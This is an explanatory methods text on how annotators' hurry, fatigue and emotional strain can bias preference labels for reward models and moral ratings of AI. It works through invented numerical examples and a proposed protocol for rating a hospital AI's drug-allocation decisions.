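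Disagreement between annotators is a poor measure of fatigue. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories and agreed barely more than expected by chance. One preferred the story from the newer "reasoning" model in 80% of pairs, and another in 37%. The researchers' checks suggested that the students disagreed because of different tastes rather than carelessness.

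None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to be hurried, tired or interrupted while they compared a model's answers. These conditions could plausibly change preference labels, but the size and direction of any change are unknown.

### The rater state bias hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk provide a way to describe such a change and test for it. They distinguish the conditions of annotation from the *rater state*, which covers the annotator's emotions, attention and self-control while working. They then let the scores in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the state, s:

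P_s(A preferred) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

Developers usually have no record of each annotator's state, so they train the reward model on labels from all states mixed together. The preference it learns is the average:

P(A preferred) = average of P_s(A preferred) over all states, weighted by how common each state is

The effects of annotators' states cancel out as labels accumulate if they push labels in random directions, but not if a common state consistently favours the same kind of answer. Suppose annotators prefer answer A with probability p₀ in their normal state, and a fraction f of the labels come from a state that changes this probability by δ. The average probability of preferring A is then p₀ + f × δ.

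Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with long exposure to stressful or distressing work. They suggest that strained annotators come to prefer answers that validate a person's feelings immediately and delay any advice. They make five predictions:

| Prediction | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| Annotators prefer validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content accumulates | Companies' private records of individual annotators |
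| A model validates feelings most in answers about trauma or loneliness and least in neutral ones | The model's answers |
| Models trained with different groups of annotators, under different conditions, differ most on distressing prompts | Models with known differences in annotation |
| Affected models validate more and redirect people to help less | Models with known differences in annotation |
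| Affected models respond to borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, with support more often than with a stock refusal | Models with known differences in annotation |

For comparison, they assume that if a company simply trained its model to be agreeable, the model would become warmer on every subject by about the same amount.

The proposed audit would use 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. Auditors would collect at least five answers to each prompt from every model, then measure features such as the density of validating phrases and how early the first one appears. A planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available model, to test whether these measurements are reliable.

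The paper offers a hypothesis, not evidence that annotators' states affected any deployed model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they infer nothing about how any specific model was trained. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from people who compare answers.

Even a clear result from the audit would leave the cause uncertain, because a company may want its model to respond to grief with immediate sympathy. Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and a rise in their preference for validating answers could still reflect a change in the tasks they received. According to the paper, establishing a cause would take a controlled annotation experiment or a design that separates exposure from changes in the tasks.

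### How hurried labels could reverse a preference

The same formula can describe hurried annotators. In this invented example, unhurried annotators prefer answer A to the ambulance question, with a gap of 0.4, so 59.9% choose it. Hurried annotators have a gap of −0.6, so only 35.4% choose A, perhaps because many don't reach the reasons in A's last paragraph. The experiments on human dilemmas give no firm reason to expect a shift in this direction.

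If 30% of the labels are hurried, the share for A is:

0.7 × 59.9% + 0.3 × 35.4% = 52.5%

If half the labels are hurried, 47.7% of all labels favor A, and the reward model learns to prefer B. The preference switches from A to B once about 40% of the labels are hurried. The last column of the table shows how often the trained model would give A if it began with no preference and λ were 0.1.

| Hurried labels | Labels for A | Learned gap | Trained model gives A |
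|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 0.40 | 98% |
| 30% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 50% | 47.7% | −0.09 | 28% |

In practice, the trained model would choose among many possible answers, and the reward model wouldn't fit this pair exactly.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct the bias from hurried ones. Suppose the labels are independent and half are hurried. With 100 labels, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the data could easily favour either answer. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to 1 point and the result will almost certainly favour B. The estimate is still 12 points below the preference of unhurried annotators.

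Developers often test a reward model by checking whether it predicts labels held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can't reveal the problem if the same annotators produced those labels under the same conditions.

Shared conditions create a second problem. Annotators who work for the same contractor may have the same deadline and see similar material, so their labels may be correlated, like one person's repeated answers in the self-driving-car studies. The same correction, with n annotators who each give one label and a correlation of ρ between any two, gives the effective number of independent labels:

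n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 20 annotators and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of annotators is 20 ÷ 2.9, or about 7. The margin of error on the share who prefer A grows from about 22 percentage points to 37. Hiring more people from the same contractor adds little, because the effective number cannot exceed 10 at this correlation. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

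Correlation between annotators makes the measured share for A less precise but does not change its expected value. The reversal in the example would occur even if annotators were independent, as long as half the labels were hurried.

### Whether a label records a preference at all

The example assumes that unhurried annotators have a preference for the reward model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue, especially for questions about values. Some responses are *non-attitudes*, which people with no opinion give because the task requires an answer. Others are *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. An annotator who has never thought about how to allocate ambulances could give either kind of response.

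Ghafouri and colleagues say that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they don't measure its effect. They also discuss *satisficing*, or giving the first answer that seems good enough, and suggest checking for it by varying the order of the options annotators see.

Suppose 30% of annotators choose the first answer they read, while the others choose A at the unhurried rate of 59.9%. If the order is random, A receives 56.9% of the labels, so satisficing weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it. If B always comes first, A receives 41.9%.

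The researchers looked for unstable responses in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score a model's answers, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

In PluriHarms, people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When an annotator rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

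The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency reflects a bias towards permissiveness as well as noise.

Part of the link could come from the scale itself. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and random clicking pulls an annotator's average towards 50, lowering it if most prompts should be rated above 50. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. Neither analysis varied the time allowed, so neither can show how much of the inconsistency came from hurrying.

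Defenders of current practice can reply that inconsistent labels still contain information. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and training a model on that preference is reasonable. Developers can also use statistical models that allow for differences between annotators and items, which could in principle account for both systematic and random errors. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these tools exist and that the 75% interpretation is often right, but object that a non-attitude contains no preference to recover and that a model shouldn't learn from variation caused by wording or order.

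The reply is strong when the data include the conditions under which annotators worked. In the ambulance example, a developer who knew which labels were hurried could estimate the gap separately for hurried and unhurried labels, and recover the unhurried gap of 0.4. Without that information, a 52.5% share for A could come from a workforce in which 30% of labels were hurried, or from unhurried annotators who only slightly prefer A. Both cases produce the same share, so no statistical model could distinguish them using the share alone.

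## Designing a study that collects moral ratings of AI

Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone how many raters were in a hurry, so they have to choose the raters' conditions in advance and record them with every answer. The right conditions depend on what the ratings are for. A hospital choosing a rule for its AI system needs a different kind of judgement from a press office that wants to predict the public's reaction to the system's first controversial decision.

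### Considered or quick judgements

A rater with plenty of time can read the whole scenario, work out how each option would affect each person, and give reasons that others can examine. A rule may also stay in force for years, so it should rest on answers raters would give again. Looking for reasons can also change the answer. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but didn't affect their sensitivity to consequences.

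Raters may change their answers even when they have no time limit. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants had no countdown, yet they departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time when the choice was controversial. They were making the decision themselves rather than judging an AI's, but the researchers wanted to know how reliable such answers would be for training an AI.

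Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found changes of 6–20% among 404 people in a similar study. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or been getting tired, and Keswani and colleagues say choices alone can't show which. Raters who answer slowly can also be using the extra time to rationalise a first impression.

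One reason to collect hurried ratings is that they may better predict people's first reactions to an AI's decision, since many will learn about it from a headline and react before they know the details. Hurried raters also have less time to rationalise or to work out which answer looks best. But hurry may not make people more candid, since the Americans who had to answer a questionnaire quickly gave more socially desirable answers. A countdown in a private survey also differs from a headline, which people can reread, ignore or discuss with friends.

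Researchers have to decide what the ratings are for before they set a time limit. A hospital choosing a rule for its AI system should collect considered judgements. Researchers predicting the public's first reactions should collect quick ones, based on a description as short as the one the public will see. To find out whether nurses will accept the system's advice during a busy shift, researchers should have nurses judge it under the demands of a busy shift. Without a stated purpose, researchers have no grounds for preferring five seconds to thirty, and they may favour whichever condition gives the result they like.

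### A protocol for an AI that allocates a scarce treatment

Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug left. It could save one patient who needs the whole course or three who need a third of it each, and anyone who goes without will die. The single patient arrived first. An AI system will allocate the drug, and the hospital asks a research team what people think the system should do. Because the hospital wants a rule, the team treats considered judgements as its main result. It also collects ratings under time pressure and cognitive load, because the hospital plans to ask busy staff for ratings later and needs to know how much their working conditions might affect their answers.

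Each rater judges eight scenarios, which vary the size of the groups, the order of arrival and the chances of survival. In two of them the larger group also arrived first, so the number of lives and the order of arrival both favour treating it. Most answers against the larger group in those two scenarios will be mistakes, so the team can use them to roughly estimate the error rate for each condition.

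To choose a time limit, the team first runs a pilot with about 40 people and no limit. The software records the time they spend reading each scenario separately from the time they take to answer once the question appears. If half the answers take less than six seconds, a six-second limit would leave many raters unaffected, so the team might choose four seconds. It should then test that limit on a few more people, because too short a limit will cause slips and missed answers.

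In the main study, all raters read the scenario at their own pace, then press a key to bring up the question and any countdown. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi et al., 2024) used nearly this design for dilemmas about human action. Its 53 student participants read the background in their own time, then had either eight seconds or unlimited time to read the proposed act and respond. In cases like the trolley switch, 71% of responses were utilitarian with the time limit and 68% without it. In cases like the footbridge, the figure was 22% in both groups. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the time limit.

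The hospital's team goes further and puts every fact in the reading stage, so raters may make up their minds before the countdown starts, as Bruno's participants could. If timed raters spend longer reading than the others, they are probably using some of that time to deliberate.

Before the rating question appears, raters answer short factual questions about how many patients would die under each option and who arrived first. Anyone who gets one wrong rereads the text, tries again and stays in the study. Asking only about deaths could make the numbers seem more important and push raters towards treating the larger group.

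Factual questions won't reveal raters who understand the moral question differently. A rater who takes "should" to mean "is legally required to" could pass every check and answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews, among other methods, to find such differences, and the pilot is a convenient time to hold them.

The software randomly assigns each rater to one of three groups. Unhurried raters have no time limit, and timed raters have four seconds to answer. Loaded raters have no time limit, but they see a scattered pattern of dots after the factual questions and must remember it and reproduce it after answering. The other two groups do the same with an easy pattern, so that everyone does the same tasks. Raters stay in one group throughout because, as Del Popolo Cristaldi et al. point out, people who have been hurrying may keep hurrying after the time limit is gone.

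The group without time pressure should be free to answer immediately. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* describes an experiment on social decisions in which one group had to wait ten seconds before responding. The paper notes that many participants in that group had probably decided during the wait, so the recorded times couldn't show how long they took to decide.

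Another option is to collect both a rushed and a considered judgement from the same rater. Two of the studies in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* used a two-response method, in which people first gave a rating under time pressure and load and could then reconsider. This method needs fewer raters, but people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

The team also has to check that each manipulation worked. In *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, people who planned to deliberate took 9.5 seconds in one study, compared with 5.6 seconds for people who planned to answer spontaneously. In another study, those who planned to deliberate averaged 8.46 seconds, the same as a control group.

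Average response time is a misleading check on whether a countdown made raters hurry. In Del Popolo Cristaldi et al.'s trolley-like dilemmas, the average was 10.4 seconds without a limit and 5.7 with one. Some of that drop would have occurred even if nobody had hurried, because the eight-second limit removed every slower answer from the average. A better check is the share of all raters, including those who miss the deadline, who answer within three seconds. Cutting off slow answers can't raise that share, so an increase would show that people sped up. To check cognitive load, the team can measure how accurately raters reproduce the dots.

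The answer screen offers three choices: treat the one, treat the three, or no preference. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of an option like "no preference" by asking 122 people fifteen questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Sixty of them had to choose a patient. The other 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30% of their answers.

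In the forced-choice group, 83% of answers favoured the more popular patient. In the other group, the figure was 89% excluding coin flips and 77% counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. Neither way of counting matched the forced-choice result, so the hospital's team should report "no preference" as a separate answer.

McElfresh and colleagues suggest that raters may be undecided because the options seem equally good, because both seem unacceptable, or because each has advantages that the other lacks. A study can ask raters who chose "no preference" which reason applied, but only after the last scenario, so that the question doesn't affect their answers. Offering a "no preference" option also matters when researchers compare an AI's choices with people's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that people chose a coin flip more often than language models did, a difference that a forced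 choice would have hidden.

Two scenarios appear again at the end of the session, with the options swapped left to right. A week later, everyone judges the original eight scenarios again with no time limit and no dots. Suppose 22% of timed raters' answers change between the sessions, compared with 15% for unhurried raters. Only the extra 7 percentage points can be due to the time limit, because 15% would have changed anyway.

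People who change their answers also provide worse training data. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's own choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. But getting participants to return for repeat sessions is difficult. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five.

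Finally, the software records response times, breaks and device type. A rater who leaves the page for two minutes may have been interrupted, and one using a phone may need longer to read the same text. The software needs to record only how long the rater was away, not what they were doing.

The table gives the basis for each choice and its main drawback. Most of the experimental evidence comes from people judging human actions or choosing patients themselves, so applying it to ratings of an AI is an assumption.

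| Choice | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot the reading and answering times | General survey method | Extra time and participants |
| Separate reading from answering | Experiments on human dilemmas | Raters may decide while reading |
| Check comprehension before the rating | General survey method | The questions may make some facts more prominent |
| Assign each rater to one condition | General experimental method | More raters than if everyone tried every condition |
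| Check the manipulations | Experiments in which an instruction had no measurable effect | May show that the study needs repeating |
| Offer "no preference" | Experiments on kidney allocation; a survey on self-driving cars | Fewer stated preferences, and an easy way to avoid thinking |
| Repeat scenarios later | Repeated surveys on kidney allocation | Extra payment and many dropouts |
| Record times, breaks and devices | General survey method | Some loss of privacy |

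### What a fast answer can mean

Deleting answers that look too quick can remove valid ratings. A fast answer may come from a careless rater, but it may also come from an easy scenario or from someone with a firm view on a question that divides other people. For example, a rater convinced that patients should always be treated in order of arrival won't need long to choose the single patient who came first.

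Kim and colleagues found that Moral Machine users answered clear-cut dilemmas fastest, which is the best evidence from ratings of AI on whether to delete fast answers. Deleting the fastest answers would remove too many clear-cut cases and make people look more undecided than they are. Kim and colleagues instead suggested using a quick decision as a clue to how much more the user valued one outcome than the other.

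*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) develop this idea for reward models. Both use a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a rater gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap between the options' scores. If the thresholds are at +a and −a:

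P(A preferred) = σ(2 × a × gap)

average time = (a ÷ gap) × tanh(a × gap)

Here σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry model, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* sets the threshold at ½, which makes the first formula identical to Bradley-Terry. A lower threshold can represent a careless rater, who settles for less evidence. The table applies the formulas to invented cases, with time in arbitrary units.

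| Rater and scenario | Gap | Threshold | Average time | Prefers A | Same answer if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, close call | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 60% | 52% |
| Careful, clear case | 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 98% | 96% |
| Careless, close call | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 57% | 51% |
| Careless, clear case | 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 94% | 89% |

The careful rater judging a clear case and the careless rater judging a close one take the same time on average. Asking the same question again helps tell them apart, because the careful rater gives the same answer 96% of the time and the careless rater only 51%. The repeated scenarios in the protocol therefore make response times easier to interpret.

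Research on choices about money supports the same caution. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) had 25 people make 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices were faster, at about 2.8 seconds compared with 3.1 for generous ones, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option. The faster times therefore don't show that selfishness is intuitive. People who were usually selfish took longer over generous choices, and the most generous people showed the reverse.

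Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) point out in *Commentary: Fairness is intuitive* that a fast answer need not be intuitive, even if intuitive answers are fast. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* adds that the faster of two groups may still have had enough time to deliberate.

Deleting fast answers may not improve the data much. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people gave their usual answer to a repeated pair 93.1% of the time. That fell only slightly, to 93.0%, 92.8% and 92.1%, when the analysis kept only answers that took at least three, six or nine seconds. For the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. But the study had already removed sessions in which participants failed an attention check, so it may underestimate the harm that careless raters do in a less closely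 checked survey.

The hospital's team should keep fast answers and look for other signs of carelessness, such as errors in the scenarios where both considerations agree, choosing the same side of the screen every time, or contradicting an earlier answer within the same session. It can still set a minimum response time in advance and count any answer too fast to be a response to the question as missing. Del Popolo Cristaldi et al. used a minimum of 150 milliseconds.

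### Analysing the answers

The main analysis is intent-to-treat, so it keeps every rater in their assigned group, including people who ignored the dots or answered slowly. This avoids bias from exclusions but can shrink the estimated effect. A second analysis can include only the raters who followed the instructions, if the team labels it as secondary.

For missing answers, the team reports the two extreme cases, like those calculated for the 15-second survey. If 5% of the timed group's answers are missing, the group's share for any option could vary by 5 percentage points between those cases. Recruiting more people won't narrow that range. Losing fewer answers helps more, as does asking the missed questions again at the end without a time limit. Those late answers can't replace timed ones, but they show whether the people who ran out of time held different views.

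Because each rater gives several answers, and many people judge each scenario, the team can use a *mixed model*, which allows for both kinds of repetition:

log odds of treating the larger group = baseline + condition + rater + scenario

The rater term allows some people to favour larger groups more than others do, and the scenario term allows some scenarios to attract more support than others. The effect of a time limit may also vary by scenario, as it did in the human dilemmas, so the model should include a term for that too. With only eight scenarios, the estimate of that variation will be rough, and the conclusions shouldn't extend far beyond scenarios like these.

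Response time should not be a control variable when comparing conditions. The time limit is meant to change how long people take, so comparing only raters who took equally long would bring back the problem of excluding people by speed.

The report should give the following for each condition, in numbers as well as percentages:

- how many people the software assigned, and how many dropped out or missed answers
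- the shares for each option, including "no preference"
- the results of the comprehension and manipulation checks
- the exact question, the time limit and the pilot times behind it

Readers can't work out the percentages in each condition from an odds ratio alone, so a study needs to report them too, which takes little extra work. Percentages from small groups are uncertain, so each needs a confidence interval. These reporting rules come from general survey and experimental methods.

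### How many raters to recruit

If each person gives one answer, the number needed in each of two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares in the two groups. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

| Shares to compare | Where the difference comes from | Raters per group |
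|---|---|---|
| 21.5% and 36.5% | Frank and colleagues' first online study | about 140 |
| 40% and 48% | A gap like the one in their laboratory study | about 600 |
| 60.8% and 64.4% | The survey with a 15-second limit | about 2,900 |

The last figure uses the unrounded shares, and the rounded ones give about 2,800. Planning for the 8-point gap is safer, because a team that planned for the largest published effect would recruit 140 people per group and probably miss an effect half that size.

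The hospital's study compares two groups with the unhurried one, which gives it two chances of a false positive. Using a 2.5% significance level for each comparison raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.24 and the required sample from 600 raters per group to about 730. However, each rater answers eight questions, which reduces the number of raters needed. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2, eight answers provide as much information as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 3.3, independent ones. The study would then need about 220 raters per group, plus extra to cover dropouts. The 0.2 is a guess until the pilot provides an estimate.

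Testing whether pressure affects ratings of an AI more than ratings of a human takes far more people. That test needs four groups and compares two differences, so the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × s² ÷ D²

Here s² is the variance of a single answer and D is the difference of differences. The variance is 0.2 when about 28% or 72% of raters choose an option. If time pressure moved ratings of the AI by 15 percentage points and ratings of a human doctor by 7.5, D would be 7.5 points, or 0.075. Detecting it would take about 1,100 raters in each group, or roughly 4,500 in all. A comparison of two groups could detect a 7.5-point difference with about a quarter of that total.

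### When conditions change the ratings

Suppose 60% of unhurried raters would treat the three patients, compared with 52% of timed raters. The team should first check how much of this difference guessing could explain. Suppose also that timed raters choose the smaller group in 10% of the scenarios where both considerations favour the larger one, and unhurried raters never do. About 20% of the timed answers may then be guesses, since a guess would be right half the time. Guessing at that rate would lower 60% to 58%, so the other 6 points would need another explanation, such as a real change in judgement.

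The simplest response is to report both figures with the conditions that produced them. This takes almost no extra work and shows readers how much the answer depends on time. But the hospital still has to choose a rule, and someone with a preferred answer can quote whichever figure supports it. Naming the main condition before collecting data prevents most of this selective quoting.

If the hospital already had ratings from hurried staff and wanted considered ones, the most reliable but most expensive remedy would be to collect them all again. It could start more cheaply by collecting unhurried ratings for a random sample of the scenarios. If the ratings barely change, the old data may be good enough. If they change by different amounts in different scenarios, adding a fixed number of points to every old rating won't correct them, and the hospital will need new ratings for the remaining scenarios.

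Weighting is useful when the results will be applied to people in different conditions. If a press office expects 70% of the public to skim the news and 30% to read it carefully, its forecast of support for treating the three would be 0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 60%, or 54.4%. The accuracy of the forecast depends on the guess that 70% will skim and the assumption that skimming resembles a four-second limit. The press office should choose the weights before it sees the ratings and show how the forecast would change if the weights were wrong.

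The hospital should give the timed ratings no weight when it sets its rule, however many people gave them, because it asked for considered judgements. A developer training a reward model could likewise discard hurried preference labels if it had recorded which labels were hurried. Those records would also help it test for rater state bias. Keeping the records takes little effort, but discarding hurried labels leaves less training data, and replacing them means paying annotators for more time.
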